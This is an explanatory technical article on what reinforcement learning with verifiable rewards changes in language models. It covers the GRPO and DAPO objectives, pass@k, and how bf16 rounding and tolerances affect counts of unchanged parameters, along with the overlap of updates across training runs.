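# Sparse parameter updates and high-entropy forking tokens in reinforcement learning for reasoning

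## What does reinforcement learning do to a language model, and what could be local about it?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers who compared models before and after this stage have reported two kinds of localisation. Most of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have the same values after training as before, and most of the effect on the text falls on a minority of word choices. Both reports have added to a suspicion that this training teaches a model little that is new.

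### How a model produces text, and two ways to train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text generated so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling procedure draws one token from this next-token distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 successive draws, each conditional on all the earlier ones, and a different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. Users can adjust the distribution by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. Values below 1 make the most likely token even more likely, while values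 above 1 spread the probability more evenly across tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on texts from an outside source, such as worked solutions by people or a stronger model. At every position, the algorithm raises the probability of the token in the text, regardless of what the model would have generated there.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers and an automatic check scores them, so the model has no supplied text to imitate. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the later training stages of open models, introduced the name. Its method kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the second model that scores the answers with a verification function. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write that the reward is usually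 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, sometimes with an added reward for correct formatting. In programming, the check is a set of unit tests.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the model in reinforcement learning terms as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A reward for the final answer comes only after the last token. The intermediate steps receive no reward of their own, so the algorithm has no direct information about which of the 2,000 sampled tokens made the answer right or wrong.

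*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. The update is a sum over tokens, where each term is a direction that raises one token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, and the text comes from the model in training or a very recent version of it. Researchers call such text on-policy data, and a method that trains on it can only raise or lower the probability of text the model has produced.

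The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. In mathematics it is often a purely pretrained model, and researchers then call the training "zero RL". Yue and colleagues note that open projects in programming usually start from a model that has already gone through instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Comparing such a model before and after reinforcement learning shows the effect of the reinforcement learning without that of the earlier fine-tuning.

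### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, comparable in size to the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's reward with the group's average instead.

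Suppose the model samples eight answers to one question and three of them are correct. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains a false start that the model later corrected, the tokens of the false start also get +1.29.

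The update then raises the log-probability of every token in the three correct answers and lowers it for every token in the five wrong ones. The advantages sum to zero across the group, since three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, up to rounding. So if all eight answers were equally long and began with the same token, the pushes on that token would cancel, and a net push would remain only where the correct and wrong answers differ.

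The size of a push also depends on how probable the token already was. If the model sampled a token with probability p, the slope of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. In a correct answer, a token sampled at probability 0.99 receives a push of about 0.013 on its logit, and one sampled at 0.5 receives about 0.65, before any weighting for length.

The full objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible, is an average over the G answers in the group and over the tokens in each:

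J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ] − β·KL }

Here |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, A is its advantage, and r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Two parts of the formula restrain how much training changes the model.

The first limit on the update is clipping. The ratio r starts at 1. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by a fifth, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by a fifth, because the clipped term is then constant. Clipping limits only how far the model moves on one batch of samples, since the updated model generates the next batch and r starts again at 1. It also has no effect unless the model is updated more than once on the same batch.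 *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so r was still 1 when the algorithm computed the gradient.

The second limit on how far training moves the model is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty, which is subtracted from the training objective, is zero when the current model agrees with a frozen reference model, normally the one that training started from, and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike clipping, the penalty does not reset with each batch, so it keeps the trained model near its starting point for as long as the reference stays fixed.

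### What DAPO changes

DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization, is a revision of GRPO from the company ByteDance and university partners. *DAPO* (2025) gives this objective:

J = (1/Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ r·A, clip(r, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high)·A ]

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move well away from where it began, so penalizing that movement serves no purpose.

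The upper clip is looser, at 0.28, while the lower one stays at 0.2, because a proportional limit allows unlikely tokens only small absolute increases. With an upper clip of 0.2, a token at probability 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit it, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the gradient. Rising by 20% per batch, that token would need about 22 batches to pass 0.5, compared with 16 under the looser clip.

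DAPO also discards questions on which the whole group succeeds or the whole group fails. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The algorithm keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. It weights all tokens in the group equally. GRPO instead averages the loss within each answer first, so a token in a 200-token answer weighs ten times as much as one in a 2,000-token answer. Finally, DAPO replaces the sudden penalty for answers cut off at the maximum length with one that grows as answers approach that length.

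These choices matter for localisation because two RLVR runs can differ in whether anything keeps the model close to its starting point and in how quickly an improbable token can become probable. A result from one algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

### Measuring uncertainty and reach

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at one position. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. If it gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that entropy is a property of the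 position, not of the word that appears there. The same word can be nearly certain at one position and one of several options at another, so the entropy differs between the two. Entropy also rises with temperature, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution.

Pass@k measures what a model can reach if it may try more than once. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

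pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that usually fails a problem in one attempt can still be likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If it solves the problem in 1% of samples, pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, so pass@256 is about 92%.

Nobody knows p exactly, and checking whether any of only k samples is correct gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number of samples, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated the share of all subsets of size k that contain at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the group of eight with three correct, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 64%. Putting the observed rate of 3/8 into the simpler formula gives 61%, an example of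 the bias that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over many problems, and the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A second model that solves every problem 5% of the time scores 5% at k = 1 and nearly 100% at k = 256. The first model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though the second can solve more of the problems when given many attempts.

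In mathematics, pass@k usually checks only the final answer, so a large k gives lucky guesses more chances to count as solutions. Lucky guesses are much less likely to pass unit tests for code. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so pass@k is informative only at values of k that are practical to run. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best setting was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

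### Two senses of "local"

A model consists of large matrices of numbers, its parameters, and a change to the model can be local if training changes only some of them. Update sparsity is the share of parameters whose stored values are the same before and after training. Most models store their parameters in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format coarse enough that rounding can leave a value unchanged after a very small adjustment.

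A change can also be local in the text, meaning that training alters the next-token distribution at only some positions in an answer. Some researchers look for positions where the model was uncertain, and call the tokens generated there forking tokens. Others compare the next-token distributions of the base and trained models and look for positions where they differ. The two methods can pick out different tokens, because training does not necessarily change the distribution at an uncertain position.

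Neither sense implies the other. Changing a few parameters that affect every prediction could shift the distribution at every position, and changing every parameter slightly could leave most token choices almost the same. Suppose training lowers one token's logit by 0.5 relative to its competitor's at every position in a text. Where the model favoured that token by 0.99 to 0.01, its probability would drop to about 0.984. Where the two were evenly split, it would drop from 0.5 to about 0.38. A uniform change in the logits would then look concentrated at the uncertain positions in the text, because the same shift has less effect on probabilities that are close to 0 or 1.

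The GRPO and DAPO objectives contain no term that limits changes to a few parameters or a few tokens. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, and the gradient reaches every trainable parameter. If the changes are still local, that must come from the data, the optimiser, the number format or the structure of the starting model.

### Reweighting or new abilities?

On the reweighting view, RLVR raises the probability of successful behaviours that the base model already has and creates no new ones. *DeepSeekMath* suggested in 2024 that the gain came from promoting correct responses already among the model's likely outputs, and Yue and colleagues stated the view most fully a year later. An on-policy algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples, so it has no success to reinforce if no sampled answer is correct. There are so many possible token sequences that blind search would almost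 never find a correct solution, so the habits acquired in pretraining have to guide the sampling. Those habits also limit it, because text that strays far from them is mostly nonsense and earns no reward. If this view is right, training should turn a solution that the base model finds once in a hundred attempts into one that it finds most of the time, and the base model, given enough attempts, should solve whatever the trained model solves.

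The rival view is that RLVR builds abilities the base model lacked. Part of its appeal comes from earlier reinforcement learning programs that discovered strategies for Go and Atari games by themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an argument that does not rest on this analogy. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model gets all five right with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.0024, and 128 attempts will probably all fail. Training on easier problems, where success is common enough to reward, could raise the success rate for each step to 70%, and the model would then get all five right 17% of the time. It could now solve a problem that was previously out of reach in practice, without ever having been rewarded for solving it. On this account, a model can gain the ability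 to solve new problems by becoming more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also defends the claim that RLVR can make previously unsolvable problems solvable for a model.

The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as having an ability. In the five-step example, the base model's chance of at least one success is 27% in 128 attempts, 46% in 256 and 92% in 1,024. A strict adherent of the reweighting view can say that the base model could already produce the solution, and an opponent can reply that nobody would credit a person with a skill they showed once in 400 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proposes a middle position, in which short training runs mainly draw out latent ability, while sustained ones can add a modest amount of real reasoning.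 The answer would then depend on how long the training lasts and on the model it starts from.

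## How many of the parameters does reinforcement learning change?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters kept the same value, depending on the model. With SFT, only 6% to 15% did. They concluded that reinforcement learning changes a small subnetwork, some 5% to 30% of the parameters, and leaves the rest effectively unchanged.

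Other researchers have since repeated the count with stricter tests of equality and in other number formats. Their percentages differ widely, and in the most precise format almost every parameter changes.

### What the first count measured

Update sparsity has a simple formula. If θ⁰ and θ¹ are the lists of all n parameters before and after training, then

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. If 1.4 billion of a model's 7 billion parameters differ, the sparsity is 80%. The term describes the update only. The trained model is as full of non-zero numbers as its base model was.

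All the models were in bf16, which has limited precision, so Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as unchanged if its value changed by no more than 10⁻⁵. They took this tolerance from the PyTorch library's default for checking gradients.

The ten pairs came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In four of them, the model trained on-policy. The sparsity was 68.5% for the GRPO model from *DeepSeekMath*, 77.0% for a model trained with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps, 80.8% for a PPO model called Math-Shepherd, and 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used GRPO. In the other six pairs, the model learned from a fixed collection of answers labelled as better or worse. Both results above 90% came from these preference methods. Sparsity was 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the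 probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one, and 96.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a related method called KTO.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most informative of the ten models. Eight of the base models had already gone through SFT, so they may have needed little further change during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86.0% of its parameters still counted as unchanged.

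The endpoints of the published ranges are less certain than they look. An appendix to the paper reports 53.2% for another model, trained with a preference method called ORPO, which is well below the main text's minimum of 68.5%. The SFT range is based on three pairs: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that became Tulu 3, and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics.

### Sparse, but spread over the whole network

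A language model is a stack of layers, each with several weight matrices. In a DPO model and a PRIME model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed parameters were spread across the layers and matrices, nearly all of which had about the same sparsity. The exception was layer normalisation, a small set of parameters in each layer that rescale the signals passing through, which hardly changed. In *Sparsity Curse*, a study of how to merge separately trained models, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the middle of the network and few changes in the matrices at the two ends, which turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into token scores.

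The updates also had nearly full rank, which surprised some readers because people often take both "sparse" and "low-rank" to mean "small". The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an update that changes only the diagonal entries changes 4,096 of about 16.8 million entries, or 0.02%, but it has full rank because each row's one change is in a different column. An update that adds the same amount to every entry changes all 16.8 million but has rank 1 because all its rows are identical.

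Sparse updates differ from the low-rank updates made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method. LoRA writes the update as the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 update has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, but the product generally changes every entry of the original matrix. In four models trained with reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that most entries in the update matrices were zero, but their average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They inferred that training selects a minority of parameters that can still move the matrix in almost any direction.

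This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If someone changed a random fifth of the entries in a large matrix by random amounts, the update would almost certainly have full rank too. Rank also counts every direction equally, however small the change along it, so a full-rank update can still have most of its size in a few directions. Rounding scatters small errors over the matrix, which can turn a low-rank change into a full-rank one. Full rank also doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than SFT does, found full-rank changes with every algorithm tested, including SFT.

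### How sparsity falls during training

Mukherjee and colleagues tracked how many parameters changed during training by comparing 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run with the starting model. Sparsity, the share of parameters still at their starting values, fell slowly and seemed to level off at around 80%. About 7% of the values differed from one checkpoint to the next. They reported that 72% of the parameters never changed, 20% made up the final subnetwork, and 8% changed along the way but ended where they had begun. They attributed that 8% to gradients that cancelled out and described the 72% as untouched throughout training, which implies that these parameters received no gradient.

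Mukherjee and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1-Zero as evidence that the levelling-off was real, because its training run was more than 20 times as long as the PRIME run and its sparsity was no lower. But the two models differ in many other ways, including size. R1-Zero is far larger than the PRIME model, and this may have kept its sparsity high. Within the Tulu 3 family, the larger model had a sparsity of 95.2%, against 81.4% for the smaller one. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that all their models might be severely undertrained and that much longer training might remove the sparsity, though they doubt that anyone would train for that long. Wu and colleagues also saw sparsity fall during PPO training, in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy went up and down.

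### What a 16-bit number can register

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its mantissa, which holds the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits give 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so neighbouring values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. The gap doubles at each power of two, but it is always between about 0.39% and 0.78% of the weight.

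Training software normally keeps a second copy of the parameters, called master weights, in float32, a 32-bit format whose values are spaced much more closely than bf16's. The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, adds each change to the master weights. The software then rounds a copy of them to bf16 for the model to compute with.

Suppose a weight is 0.02 and the optimiser moves it by 10⁻⁶ per step, a realistic amount in reinforcement learning. The weight lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.0313), where neighbouring bf16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, apart. If the master weight starts on a bf16 value, as it does when the base model was in bf16, it has to move half that gap, about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, before it rounds to a different value. That takes about 60 steps if they all go in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, it would take about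 3,700 steps on average, roughly the square of 60, because the typical distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Without master weights, a weight of 0.02 would never change at this step size, because rounding would discard each step before the next could add to it.

For a weight of 0.0001, by contrast, neighbouring bf16 values are only about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a single step of 10⁻⁶ moves the stored weight two values along, a change of 1%. But Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, ten times the size of that step, so they would count this weight as unchanged unless it moved by more than 10% of its value.

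Rounding and the tolerance therefore both raise the share of parameters that appear unchanged. Rounding hides small changes to large weights, and the tolerance hides small changes to small weights. The tolerance has no effect on weights with magnitudes above about 0.002, because neighbouring bf16 values there are more than 10⁻⁵ apart.

### The recount

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. A weight w and its later value ŵ count as equal if

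|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |ŵ|)

Any two different bf16 values differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so a pair passes this test only if the stored bits are identical. Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed tolerance can produce false changes and hide real ones. As an example of a false change, they give 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than 10⁻⁵ but round to the same bf16 value. That error cannot occur if both models are already in bf16, because identical stored values have a difference of exactly zero. For the models in the original study, the tolerance could only make sparsity look higher.

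The size of this difference depends on the model. Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix gives counts at several tolerances, down to 10⁻⁸. A comparison at 10⁻⁸ is nearly exact, since two different bf16 values can be that close only if both are below about 0.000002 in magnitude. Wu and colleagues used the 10⁻⁵ tolerance on two models for which Zhu and colleagues had made exact counts, which gives two more comparisons.

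| Model and training method | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact count | Unchanged, tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 75.3% | 77.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 87.6% | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
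| Math-Shepherd 7B, PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, GRPO | 53.8% | 77.4% | Zhu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder 1.5B, GRPO | 45.5% | 70.3% | Zhu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |

For the first two models, the tolerance makes almost no difference. For the last four, it adds 24 to 28 percentage points to the share of parameters counted as unchanged. In Math-Shepherd, almost 28% of all parameters moved by more than 10⁻⁶ but no more than 10⁻⁵. Bf16 values are that close together only below about 0.002 in magnitude, so at least that share of the model's weights must be very small, and the tolerance hid their changes. Under the stricter test, the 96.0% at the top of the original range falls to 71.8%. The appendix has no row for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so its 86.0% comes only from the looser test.

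In each of the 12 reinforcement learning runs that Zhu and colleagues counted, between 36% and 92% of the parameter values were unchanged, compared with between 0.6% and 18.8% in three SFT runs. All 12 used RLVR algorithms, mostly GRPO or DAPO, so they are a better sample for reasoning models than the original ten.

Sparsity appears to depend heavily on the base model. Five runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning texts, had sparsity between 36.3% and 53.8%. Runs from newer Qwen3 models, some of them already fine-tuned, had sparsity between 68.3% and 91.7%. The choice between GRPO and DAPO seems to matter less. Two runs from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one with each algorithm, had sparsity of 79.9% and 79.7%.

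The two lowest values, 38.4% and 36.3%, belong to successive versions of ProRL, a project that trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. Zhu and colleagues say the training ran for more than 3,000 steps and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. It changed nearly two-thirds of the stored values. The other three runs from this base model covered only mathematics or only programming, so the difference could come from the wider mix of tasks as well as the longer training. The ProRL results make it hard to treat the 80% from the PRIME run as a general minimum.

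### Larger steps and finer numbers

If rounding hides many changes, larger steps should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which scales each step, and report that most of the sparsity disappeared, though they do not say how many parameters changed. They call sparsity a "superficial artifact" of training's tendency to concentrate changes in certain parameters, and say that bf16 exaggerates the pattern.

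To test the role of rounding more directly, researchers can use a finer number format and keep the training otherwise the same. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose language experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, had seen sparse updates in bf16. When they repeated the training in float32, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. This result also comes without percentages, in a short passage on rejected explanations for forgetting. But the experiment changed the number format directly, which comparisons of published models could not do, and it shows that the performance gain does not depend on leaving most parameters unchanged.

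The float32 result is also relevant to Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning might preserve a model's earlier abilities because it updates so few parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In a small image-classification experiment, three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96%. They list no value for sparsity, which they had traced to bf16. Forgetting seems to depend more on how far the model's outputs shift than on how many of its parameters change.

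Zhu and colleagues caution against attributing all the unchanged weights to precision. The software they used keeps the optimiser state and gradient sums in float32, so small updates can accumulate. A weight of 0.02 that received an update of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction at every step would show a new bf16 value after about 60 steps, and their runs lasted at least 150 steps, usually with several updates in each. A weight that never changed in such a run must have received smaller updates, or updates that largely cancelled out. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a persistent bias, dependent on the base model, towards changing some regions of the network more than others. On this account, precision determines how far a parameter must move before its stored value changes, but does not explain why some parameters move further than others of similar size.

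### Single steps and whole runs

Engineers have measured the same effect from one update to the next, with the aim of sending less data between machines. Large reinforcement learning systems often train the model on one group of machines and generate its answers on another. After each update, or every few updates, the training machines must send the new parameters to the second group. If only a few bf16 values have changed, they can send just those.

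In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used GRPO to train five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on mathematics problems for 400 steps each. A typical step left about 99% of the bf16 values unchanged, and the share never fell below 98%. About 99% of the parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, so a lack of gradient does not explain why most of them stayed the same.

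Their explanation starts from Adam, the standard optimiser, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. A parameter with tiny gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients, typically around one learning rate per step and never more than about ten. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to change its bf16 value. At the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these experiments, a typical step can change only weights smaller than 256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.0008, unless the master weight is already close to a rounding boundary. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that the sizes of the weights alone would leave 95% to 98% of the values unchanged in one step. The weights that change most easily in a single step are also small enough for the 10⁻⁵ tolerance to hide the change.

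*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of number formats. It examined a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each time the training machines sent out new weights, across five kinds of reinforcement learning, including GRPO, DAPO and agent training. At each synchronisation, between 0.60% and 0.70% of the bf16 values changed, compared with more than 99.4% of the float32 master weights.

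For GRPO, they also rounded the updated weights to two other formats. In FP16, a 16-bit format with ten mantissa bits to bf16's seven, 2.43% of the values changed, compared with 0.61% in bf16. In FP8, an 8-bit format, only 0.07% changed. So the same training gave an update sparsity of 0.5%, 97.6%, 99.4% or 99.9%, depending only on the format in which they compared the weights.

Hu and colleagues also confirmed that the changes are spread widely. At each synchronisation, about 94% of the model's weight matrices and other parameter blocks contained at least one changed value. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Even so, over ten synchronisations, 98% of the expert matrices changed every time. In four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of individual bf16 values stayed the same from one synchronisation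 to the next.

The 98% and 99% figures are for single updates, so they are not comparable with the 36% to 92% for complete runs. If every step changed an independently chosen random 1% of the parameters and no change ever reversed, only 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%, would be unchanged after 400 steps. Real runs leave far more unchanged, for two reasons.

Many of the same parameters change again and again. Hu and colleagues found that early in training, about half of the values that changed at a synchronisation had already changed at an earlier one. By the tenth synchronisation, this was true of about three-quarters. The same pattern appears over a longer period in the PRIME run, where 7% of the values changed between saved copies. If that 7% had been drawn independently each time, 20 draws would have reached more than three-quarters of the parameters at least once, but Mukherjee and colleagues report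 that the run reached 28%.

The other reason is that some changes reverse. In the experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky, about 1% of the values changed per step, but fewer than 2% differed between points eight steps apart. A master weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it in one step and return in the next, so its bf16 value changes and then reverts even though the master weight barely moves.

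The bf16 sparsity is still real and useful, because the machines that generate the answers hold only the bf16 values and don't need to be sent the ones that haven't changed. Miahi and Belilovsky sent these machines only the changed values while training two 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet. The average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machines reconstructed the bf16 weights bit for bit.

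### Why SFT looks different in the same format

Rounding cannot be the full explanation, because it affects SFT as well. Developers publish both kinds of model in bf16, and SFT still changes most of the stored values. Zhu and colleagues compared two models that other researchers had trained from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, one with SFT and one with GRPO, to similar performance on mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the values unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%. They also examined an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT and then GRPO. The SFT stage left 0.6% of the values unchanged, and the GRPO stage left 69.5% of the resulting values unchanged.

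The tolerance does not explain the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT either. Without it, the share of parameters counted as unchanged after reinforcement learning falls, in some cases by about 25 percentage points, but in these comparisons it remains far above the share for SFT.

But Wu and colleagues found an SFT model in which 60.4% of the parameters counted as unchanged, and a reinforcement learning model in which only 46.5% did. Both figures use the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, so the share of parameters that were exactly unchanged would be the same or lower. Although high sparsity is typical of reinforcement learning, it does not identify the training method by itself.

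Step size probably explains part of the difference. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs smaller learning rates than SFT because large updates make it unstable. Their GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A lower learning rate leaves more weights within half a gap of where they began, whatever the source of the gradient, and Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity in reinforcement learning by raising the learning rate alone. The comparisons of published models do not hold the learning rate or the number of steps equal, so they cannot separate the effect of small steps from that of the training method. The source of the training text may matter too, since Mukherjee and colleagues also found high sparsity after SFT on a model's own correct answers.

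RLVR usually leaves most weights very close to their starting values, and SFT usually does not. If a weight starts at a bf16 value and still rounds to that value after training, it has changed by no more than about 0.2% to 0.4% of its size. More than half of the parameters meet this condition in a typical RLVR run, compared with fewer than a fifth in most of the SFT runs that these researchers examined. The original claim therefore needs rewording more than abandoning. It is wrong to say that most parameters go untouched, because nearly all of them receive gradients and change in float32. It is also too strong to call the updated subnetwork "small" in general, because exact counts for RLVR range from 8% to 64% of the parameters.

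## Where do the updates land, and why there?

Two training runs from the same base model change more of the same parameters than they would by chance. One explanation is that the base model's structure makes updates more likely in certain places. A simpler one is that small weights are the easiest to change in bf16, and both runs start with the same small weights.

### Do separate runs change the same parameters?

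Mukherjee and colleagues measured overlap with a one-sided score. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of parameters that two runs changed, then

o₁ = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁|

is the share of the first run's changed parameters that the second run changed too. If the runs chose independently, o₁ would equal the share of all parameters that the second run changed.

Two DPO runs of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, differing only in random seed, each changed 36.7% of the parameters. By chance, each run would have changed 36.7% of the parameters that the other changed, but the measured overlaps were 60.5% and 60.6%. With different training data, the overlaps were 26.7% and 67.1%, against 14.6% and 36.7% by chance. The hardest test varied the seed, data and algorithm together, comparing a DPO run with the PRIME run from the same 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME changed 59.1% of the parameters that DPO changed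 (23.0% by chance), and DPO changed 33.2% of those that PRIME changed (12.9% by chance).

Most of these runs used DPO, which does not sample answers during training. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, using the Jaccard overlap of their changed weights, |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁ ∪ I₂|. In the seven weight matrices of the 13th layer, the average overlap between pairs of runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 if each run had changed weights independently. The difference is modest. If two runs each change about 60% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is 0.43, and an overlap of 0.58 means that the second run changed about 73% of the first run's weights instead of 60%. Two of the five models are also successive versions of ProRL, so they may share part of their training.

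The changed weights form stripes. In the attention query, key and value matrices, some whole rows changed in most runs and others changed in few. In the attention output matrix, the stripes run along columns. Zhu and colleagues found that the rows and columns with the most changes were much the same after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates of a single run, even as the number of changed weights grew. Llama and Mistral models showed similar stripes.

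Training may not need to update the particular parameters where updates repeatedly land. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful RLVR training on random 1% subsets of the parameters, with almost no overlap between the subsets.

### The same places, different directions

Wu and colleagues compared updates by direction instead of location, and concluded that independent RLVR runs have almost nothing in common. They computed the cosine similarity between two models' updates in each layer, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer, both for two models with 1.5 billion parameters and for two with 7 billion.

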